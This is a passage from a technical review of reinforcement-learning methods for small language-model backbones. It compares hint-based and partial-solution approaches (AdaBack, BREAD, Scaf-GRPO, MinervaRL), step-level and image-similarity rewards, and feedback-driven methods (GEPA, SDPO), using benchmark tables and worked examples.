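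The student's backbone also limits what distillation can achieve. Wang and colleagues compared their 1.7B base model with versions trained by GRPO and by on-policy distillation, giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The distilled versions were clearly ahead with up to about 64 attempts, but the base model eventually caught up. Like RLVR, on-policy distillation seems to increase the frequency of solutions the student can already produce. Yue and colleagues' 7B results suggest that SFT on a teacher's solutions can add new ones.

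A suitable teacher may also not exist. On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and in its simplest form it requires both models to use the same tokenizer. Most commercial models don't meet one or both of these conditions. In new subjects, such as the Q programming language, there may be no model good enough to be the teacher.

### When reinforcement learning still adds something

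Reinforcement learning is most useful after distillation has raised the student's success rate but before the student solves nearly all of the training problems. The distilled 1.5B backbone in the *JustRL* experiments and Kotoge and colleagues' small search agents were at this stage. Umapathi's video model, which gained nothing from reinforcement learning, probably already solved nearly all of its training problems.

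Reinforcement learning also helps once distillation stops improving the student. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, with a 7B teacher from the same family. On-policy distillation earned more reward than GRPO at first but soon levelled off, and GRPO overtook it. The final averages were 30.8% and 31.3%, too close to show which method is better, and combining the two reached 32.5%. This is a good reason to reduce the teacher's weight as training goes on. Once a student nearly matches its teacher, it can improve further only if something else, such as a checker, determines which of its attempts are better.

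## Hints, partial solutions and feedback richer than right or wrong

A project without a suitable teacher for distillation may still have worked solutions, known answers or error messages. Several groups have used these in reinforcement learning to give a weak backbone more to learn from. Some of their methods make each problem easier so that more attempts succeed, while others replace the single score with feedback on parts of an attempt.

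Making a problem easier can greatly raise a model's success rate because errors compound across steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer. If the prompt contains the first eight steps, the model has to write only the last two. Its success rate rises to 25%, and about 90% of groups contain both correct and wrong answers.

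### Revealing part of a worked solution

Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, turned this idea into a method called AdaBack, short for adaptive backtracking. It needs a worked solution to every training problem. AdaBack reveals the first part of the solution and the model writes the rest. The share it reveals depends on how the model has done on that problem so far:

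1. AdaBack keeps a range for each problem, at first 0% to 100%, and picks a share to reveal at random from that range.
2. The model makes eight attempts to finish the solution.
3. If the average reward is below 0.5, the picked share becomes the bottom of the range. Otherwise it becomes the top, and the bottom returns to 0%.

Suppose AdaBack reveals 60% of a solution and two of eight attempts succeed. It then picks the next share to reveal from between 60% and 100%. If it picks 80% and six attempts succeed, it picks the next share from between 0% and 80%. The model therefore gets less help as it improves. One time in ten, AdaBack reveals nothing, because the trained model will have to work without help.

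The best demonstration is an artificial task. The model reads 16 bits, X₁ to X₁₆, and writes 16 pairs of bits, Y and Z. It may choose each Y freely, but each Z must follow a rule:

Zᵢ = Zᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Yᵢ ⊕ Xᵢ, with Z₀ = 0

⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. If X₁ is 1 and the model writes 1 for Y₁, then Z₁ must be 0. If X₂ is 0 and the model writes 1 for Y₂, then Z₂ must be 1.

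A model that has learned the format but not the rule gets each Z right half the time, so it gets all 16 right with probability 2⁻¹⁶, or once in 65,536 attempts. With eight rollouts per prompt, about one group in 8,192 would contain a success. The training set had 1,024 prompts, so a success would occur about once in every eight passes through it.

Amani and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B a round of SFT on the 1,024 examples, which taught it the format but not the rule. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model then stayed at a reward of 0.1, the amount for a correctly formatted wrong answer. With AdaBack, it learned the task in under 700 iterations. AdaBack first reveals everything except the last pair, so a guess is right half the time and nearly every group is informative. Once the model has learned that pair, AdaBack hides one more, so the model again has only one new step to learn.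 An older method, R3, cuts each solution at many points and trains on all the pieces mixed together. It reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

The 1B model therefore had enough parameters for the task, and ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the model never found successes to learn from. But the task suits the method unusually well because every step follows the same rule and a guess at the last step is right half the time. In mathematics the steps differ, and a weak model may fail even the last one.

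### AdaBack on mathematics problems

Amani and colleagues then trained 1B and 3B base models from the Llama 3 family, using eight rollouts per problem. Two of the five problem sets were variants of GSM8K, one with all numbers written in base 7 and the other with two problems joined into one. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Problems | Size | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | AdaBack | SFT, then AdaBack |
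|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1B | 7.9 | 36.7 | 39.2 | 43.2 |
| GSM8K | 3B | 63.7 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 70.7 |
| MATH | 1B | 6.4 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| MATH | 3B | 15.0 | 17.7 | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 1B | 6.8 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 3B | 6.6 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 12.5 |
| GSM8K in base 7 | 1B | 4.8 | 14.4 | 18.4 | 24.5 |
| GSM8K in base 7 | 3B | 4.9 | 45.4 | 43.9 | 49.9 |
| GSM8K in pairs | 1B | 0.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 11.3 |
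| GSM8K in pairs | 3B | 0.0 | 42.7 | 49.2 | 42.2 |

AdaBack beat plain GRPO by a very large margin on some sets, but AdaBack used worked solutions and plain GRPO did not. SFT on the same solutions accounts for most of the gap. When both methods started from the fine-tuned model, AdaBack beat GRPO on all five sets with the 1B model, by 2 to 10 points, but on only three of five with the 3B model, so the smaller model seems to have benefited more.

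A longer task can quickly remove the reward signal. With GRPO, the 3B base model reached 63.7% on single GSM8K problems but stayed at zero on pairs, though the unfamiliar answer format may have contributed to the failure on pairs.

On GSM8K, the 1B model's pass@k stayed well above GRPO's as k grew. This is some evidence that partial solutions can teach a model solutions it would rarely or never have sampled, because they come from outside the model.

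AdaBack did not improve on ordinary GRPO for Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K or Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH. GRPO alone soon solved nearly all the training problems, probably because pretraining had covered similar ones. AdaBack also suits long runs better than small compute budgets. Amani and colleagues trained most models for at least 10,000 iterations and used about 80,000 A100 hours in total.

How well a solution divides into steps also matters. AdaBack cuts solutions at arbitrary points, while R3 cuts them at line breaks where it can. On GSM8K, where each line is usually one step, R3 did slightly better at 1B, with 41.5% against 39.2%. On the DeepScaleR problems, whose solutions are formatted irregularly, AdaBack did better, with 9.0% against 6.6%.

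### Helping only after a group has failed

*BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses worked solutions more sparingly. The model first makes eight attempts without help. If any succeeds, training continues as in ordinary GRPO. If all eight fail, BREAD splits an expert's solution into ten pieces, adds the first five to the prompt and samples eight new attempts. If all of those fail, it reveals more pieces, and if all succeed, it reveals fewer. The search stops when a group contains both correct and wrong answers, usually after at most four extra groups, so a nominal eight rollouts per problem can become 40.

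This kind of help could apply to a large share of problems. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained a small model with plain GRPO, it failed all eight attempts at nearly half of the 256 problems in a batch.

Before developing its method, the BREAD paper tested whether a small model could simply learn from a strong model's solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on R1's solutions to 1,000 difficult questions lowered its MATH accuracy from 49.4% to 40.8%, and using a Gemini reasoning model's solutions instead lowered it to 42.6%. The 3B model's MATH score barely changed, but its GPQA score fell by at least 8 points with either set of solutions. The paper concludes that such solutions can be too complex for a small model to imitate. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model learned successfully from 800,000 R1 examples, so part of the problem may be that 1,000 examples are too few.

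In a simple example, a small model moves at random along a number line, one position at a time, and earns a reward for reaching position K. The expert jumps two or more positions at once, so the small model cannot copy any of its moves. If the small model always starts from zero, it needs attempts whose length grows with K² to have a fair chance of success. If it first starts near the end of the expert's path, and the starting point is then moved back towards zero, the length needed can grow only in proportion to K.

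The table compares BREAD with other ways of training the Qwen2.5 instruct models. NuminaMath is a large collection of competition problems, generally harder than those in MATH. The SFT runs used every expert solution, while BREAD used one for about 19% of MATH samples and 37% of NuminaMath samples when training the 3B model.

| Backbone | Problems | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | BREAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
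| 1.5B | MATH | 59.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| 3B | MATH | 68.1 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| 1.5B | NuminaMath | 34.7 | 24.2 | 36.1 |
| 3B | NuminaMath | 47.5 | 53.7 | 64.7 |

On NuminaMath, BREAD added 17 points to the 3B model's GRPO score but only 1.4 points to the 1.5B model's. The quality of the hints was probably not the main reason the 1.5B model gained so little, because DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, which had trained on far more data, scored only 36.8% on the same test.

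BREAD also needed fewer rollouts per prompt than GRPO in settings where GRPO could already learn. With the 3B model on MATH, cutting rollouts from eight to five lowered GRPO's final accuracy, while BREAD with five matched GRPO with eight. Zhang, Huang and colleagues estimate that BREAD reached the accuracy of the best competing method with 75% less compute. They count arithmetic operations, which understates the extra time BREAD spends generating text during its search.

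The hardest test of BREAD used 500 problems that a fine-tuned 3B model had failed three times in a row, with 400 for training and 100 for testing. GRPO, SFT and the two in sequence produced little or no improvement, whereas accuracy kept rising with BREAD. The model could probably have solved some of these problems with more attempts, but the comparison is still informative because every method trained on the same problems.

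A partial solution helps only if the backbone can continue it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a small model might not reach the answer even when given the entire solution. They tested the 3B model by adding increasingly long parts of the expert's solution to 200 NuminaMath prompts, and accuracy rose with the length. Developers could run the same check, which takes little compute, to find out in advance whether a smaller backbone can use such help. Training with 40% of the solution in the prompt also raised the model's accuracy on prompts with no hint.

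### Hints in words

The phrase "learning cliff" comes from *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which uses it for problems that a model fails on every attempt. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) adds that ordinary GRPO can make progress on these problems only indirectly, by training on easier ones.

Scaf-GRPO adds a hint to the prompt and lets the model write the whole solution itself. Zhang, Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 turn reference solutions into three levels of hint. The most abstract names a concept or formula, the next outlines a plan, and the most concrete gives a calculation step. The model gets no hints for the first 15% of training, because many early failures come from unfamiliar formats and disappear by themselves. After that, if the model keeps failing a problem and every attempt in a group is wrong, the method adds hints gradually, from abstract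 to concrete, until one attempt succeeds. The successful attempt then replaces one of the failures in the group.

GRPO then reinforces the hinted success like any other lone correct answer. But the update makes that solution more probable given both the problem and the hint, so the method relies on the skill carrying over to the problem without the hint, as it did in BREAD's test.

The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics tests, with one answer per problem.

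| Backbone | Before training | GRPO | Scaf-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.7 | 37.6 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 50.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 26.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 | 41.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |

The hints raised every backbone's average score by 3 to 6 points, and the smallest models did not gain the most. The averages exaggerate the benefit because they give small exams the same weight as large tests. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three quarters of the 5.7-point gain comes from two years of the AIME and an AMC exam, which have about 100 problems in total. The headline result, a rise from 30.0% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, amounts to four more problems solved. On MATH-500, the gain was 4.2 points for this model and 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

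The order and timing of hints also affected the 7B model's results. Giving hints from the first step lowered the average by about 9% in relative terms, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues attribute to dependence on the hints. Going straight to the most concrete hint gave 48.4, and revealing each hint all at once gave 47.7, both above GRPO's 45.2. Kwon and colleagues had a related problem when a 7B model wrote the opening tokens of a 1.5B model's rollouts. Training became unstable if the 7B model did this throughout, so they stopped using it after the first pass through the data.

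The method used hints on only 17.4% of samples for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reached its best checkpoint in about 12 hours, compared with 13 for GRPO. The 12 hours exclude preparing the hints, which requires reference solutions and a strong model. The student's accuracy was about 4% higher, in relative terms, with hints from DeepSeek-R1 than with hints from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A small backbone can therefore benefit from a larger model's capacity through text alone, without access to its token probabilities.

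### Explaining an answer the model has been shown

AdaBack, BREAD and Scaf-GRPO all rely on worked solutions. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) needs only the correct answers, which the checker in RLVR already has. Its models analyse cyber threats and are unrelated to the Minerva mathematics benchmark. A typical prompt describes a software flaw, such as a write outside the bounds of memory, and the model must name its entry in a standard catalogue, here CWE-787. The catalogue has 944 entries, many of them rare in pretraining text.

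The training method, MinervaRL, runs ordinary GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and adds a second loop:

1. It collects the prompts for which no rollout earned the full reward.
2. Every ten steps, it adds the correct answer to each of these prompts and has an averaged copy of the model write four short explanations that arrive at it.
3. It discards explanations that are wrong, of poor quality, or give away that the model had seen the answer.
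4. It runs a small SFT update on the remaining explanations, paired with the original prompts, which do not contain the answer.

This is a form of distillation in which the teacher is the same model given more information. The final step trains the model on the prompts it will face, whereas Scaf-GRPO trains on the hinted version. The table shows the average score over 12 cybersecurity benchmarks.

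| Backbone | Before training | GRPO | MinervaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.1 | 42.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.6 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.6 | 56.0 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.6 | 47.0 | 53.4 |

The average gain over GRPO was 4.3 points, but gains ranged from 0.4 to 6.4, and model size does not explain the differences. Most of the gain came on tasks like those in training. The 3B model averaged 46.4 on four such tasks, up from 31.5 with GRPO, and 49.3 on the other eight, up from 47.4.

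Alam and colleagues also tested whether more rollouts would work as well as MinervaRL by training the Llama 8B model with 12 rollouts per prompt instead of eight. Fewer groups had no reward, but the average score was 53.9, compared with 56.0 for eight rollouts and 60.2 for MinervaRL. The drop from 56.0 may be chance, since they ran each setting once, but the extra rollouts clearly did not match MinervaRL. A group of 12 rollouts is at most 1.5 times as likely as a group of eight to include a rare success. The 12-rollout run generated 50% more attempts, while MinervaRL made each training step about 39% longer in a brief timing test.

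When Alam and colleagues replaced the explanations with bare answers and kept the same schedule, the model scored 57.8, so seeing the answers accounted for more than a third of the improvement over GRPO. That fits a task that depends partly on remembering catalogue numbers such as 787, which a model cannot work out by reasoning if it has never learned what they stand for.

MinervaRL still requires a backbone that can write a sound explanation once it knows the answer. An 8B model can probably connect a memory flaw with its catalogue entry. Justifying the known answer to an olympiad problem is much harder, and a weak model might write a plausible argument with a gap that an answer checker would miss.

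### Scoring the steps

Another option is to keep the problem equally hard but reward more than a fully correct answer. The token-F1 reward that helped the 0.8B search agent gives partial credit for a partly correct answer. Google's *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives credit for individual steps. A strong model first solves each problem, and the method cuts its solution into steps. A solution with five steps yields four training prompts, each containing the problem and the steps so far. The model being trained reasons in its own words and then writes the next step, and the reward measures how similar this step is to the strong model's.

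Because similarity to the expert's step is a matter of degree, eight attempts usually receive different rewards even if none would have led to a correct final answer. The model also has to produce only one step at a time. The weakness is that the reward measures how similar the text is, not whether the mathematics is correct. If the expert writes (x − 2)(x − 3), a model that writes (x − 3)(x − 2) is equally right but may receive a lower reward. The method needs worked solutions and problems that divide into steps, but the backbone does not have to complete any solution to receive a signal.

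In some tasks, a program can score unfinished work without an expert's solution. *IR4RL* (Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write code that reproduces an image. A program draws the picture after each command, and the command's reward is the resulting change in similarity to the target. Suppose a blank canvas scores 0.2, and the score rises to 0.6 after one shape and 0.8 after another, then falls to 0.7 when a third covers part of the first. The three commands receive rewards of +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1, whereas ordinary GRPO would give all three the same advantage.

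Each token's total advantage combines the two signals:

A = outcome advantage + α × Σ λᵈ × Δ

The sum covers every later drawing of the picture, Δ is the change in score at each drawing, and d is the distance to it in tokens. Kaduri and colleagues set α to 10 and λ to 0.9. With that λ, a token five places before a drawing gets 59% of that drawing's reward.

The table shows the method's results on a benchmark of illustrations and icons when applied to OmniSVG-4B, which had already gone through SFT. Lower error is better.

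| Training after SFT | Pixel error, illustrations | Pixel error, icons | Average code length for illustrations, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.11 | 5.80 | 11,300 |
| GRPO on the final picture | 5.08 | 4.12 | 5,700 |
| Intermediate drawings only | 2.27 | 2.20 | 3,500 |
| Both signals | 1.17 | 1.23 | 2,500 |

Scoring the drawings takes about half of each training step, but the method was also ahead at equal training time. It improved a second model that writes TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams. The richer signal therefore helps even when groups are rarely uninformative, as is the case here because any two pictures usually have different similarity scores.

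Before reinforcement learning, the 8B version of OmniSVG was much better than the 4B version on a single attempt, but the gap nearly vanished when each model made many attempts and only the best one counted. After training with intermediate drawings, the two reached similar quality. This supports judging a backbone's capacity by what it can produce in many attempts, as the pass@k results for mathematics suggested.

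Few tasks have such a convenient measure of progress. A half-finished proof, for example, can't be scored unless someone supplies a solution to compare it with or trains another model to grade the steps, and that model needs considerable capacity to grade reasoning well.

### Learning from written criticism

A failed attempt often produces more feedback than a score, such as a program's error message or a record of every search query. This feedback can contain much more information than the single bit in a right-or-wrong reward, provided that a model can interpret it.

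*GEPA* (2025) describes a method that uses these records to improve the prompt without changing the model's parameters. It runs the system on a few examples and collects the reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. A language model then diagnoses what went wrong and proposes a new prompt, which the method tests. The method keeps a varied set of prompts that no other candidate beats on every example, and combines the lessons from them. For a search agent, the diagnosis might be that the model repeats the whole question as its query, and the new prompt would tell it to search for one fact at a time.

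GEPA's prompts improved much faster per rollout than GRPO and finished with a higher score than a GRPO run of 24,000 rollouts. GEPA also beat MIPROv2, a leading prompt optimiser, by more than 10%, including 12% higher accuracy on the 2025 AIME. But 24,000 rollouts is a short run for GRPO, about a quarter of what the 0.8B search agent used. When rollouts are limited, it may be better to use them to improve the prompt, though a longer GRPO run might have caught up.

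A better prompt can only elicit abilities the backbone already has, and the backbone must be able to follow the new instructions. The critic must also identify the real cause of a failure, but a stronger model can serve as the critic because the two models exchange only text. Prompt optimisation can also be run before reinforcement learning, since a search like GEPA's could find the kind of improvement that the 0.8B search agent got from shorter prompts.

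Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from 2026, uses written feedback to update a model's parameters. The model makes an attempt, such as a program, and receives the error message. The same model then recomputes the probability of each token in its attempt with the message in the prompt, and these probabilities serve as the teacher's in on-policy distillation. Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.60 to the symbol that made a loop run once too often. With a message in the prompt saying that the program went past the end of a list, it gives that symbol 0.10. The token's advantage is log(0.10/0.60) = −1.79, so the update lowers the probability of the symbol that caused the error.

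SDPO needs no larger teacher and no worked solution, which makes it attractive for new subjects that have neither. However, it needs a capable backbone, because the model must be able to locate its own mistake from the error message. If reading the message barely changes the model's probabilities, the advantages are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing. A developer can check this before training by having the backbone retry failed problems with and without the error message in the prompt, then comparing how many it solves.
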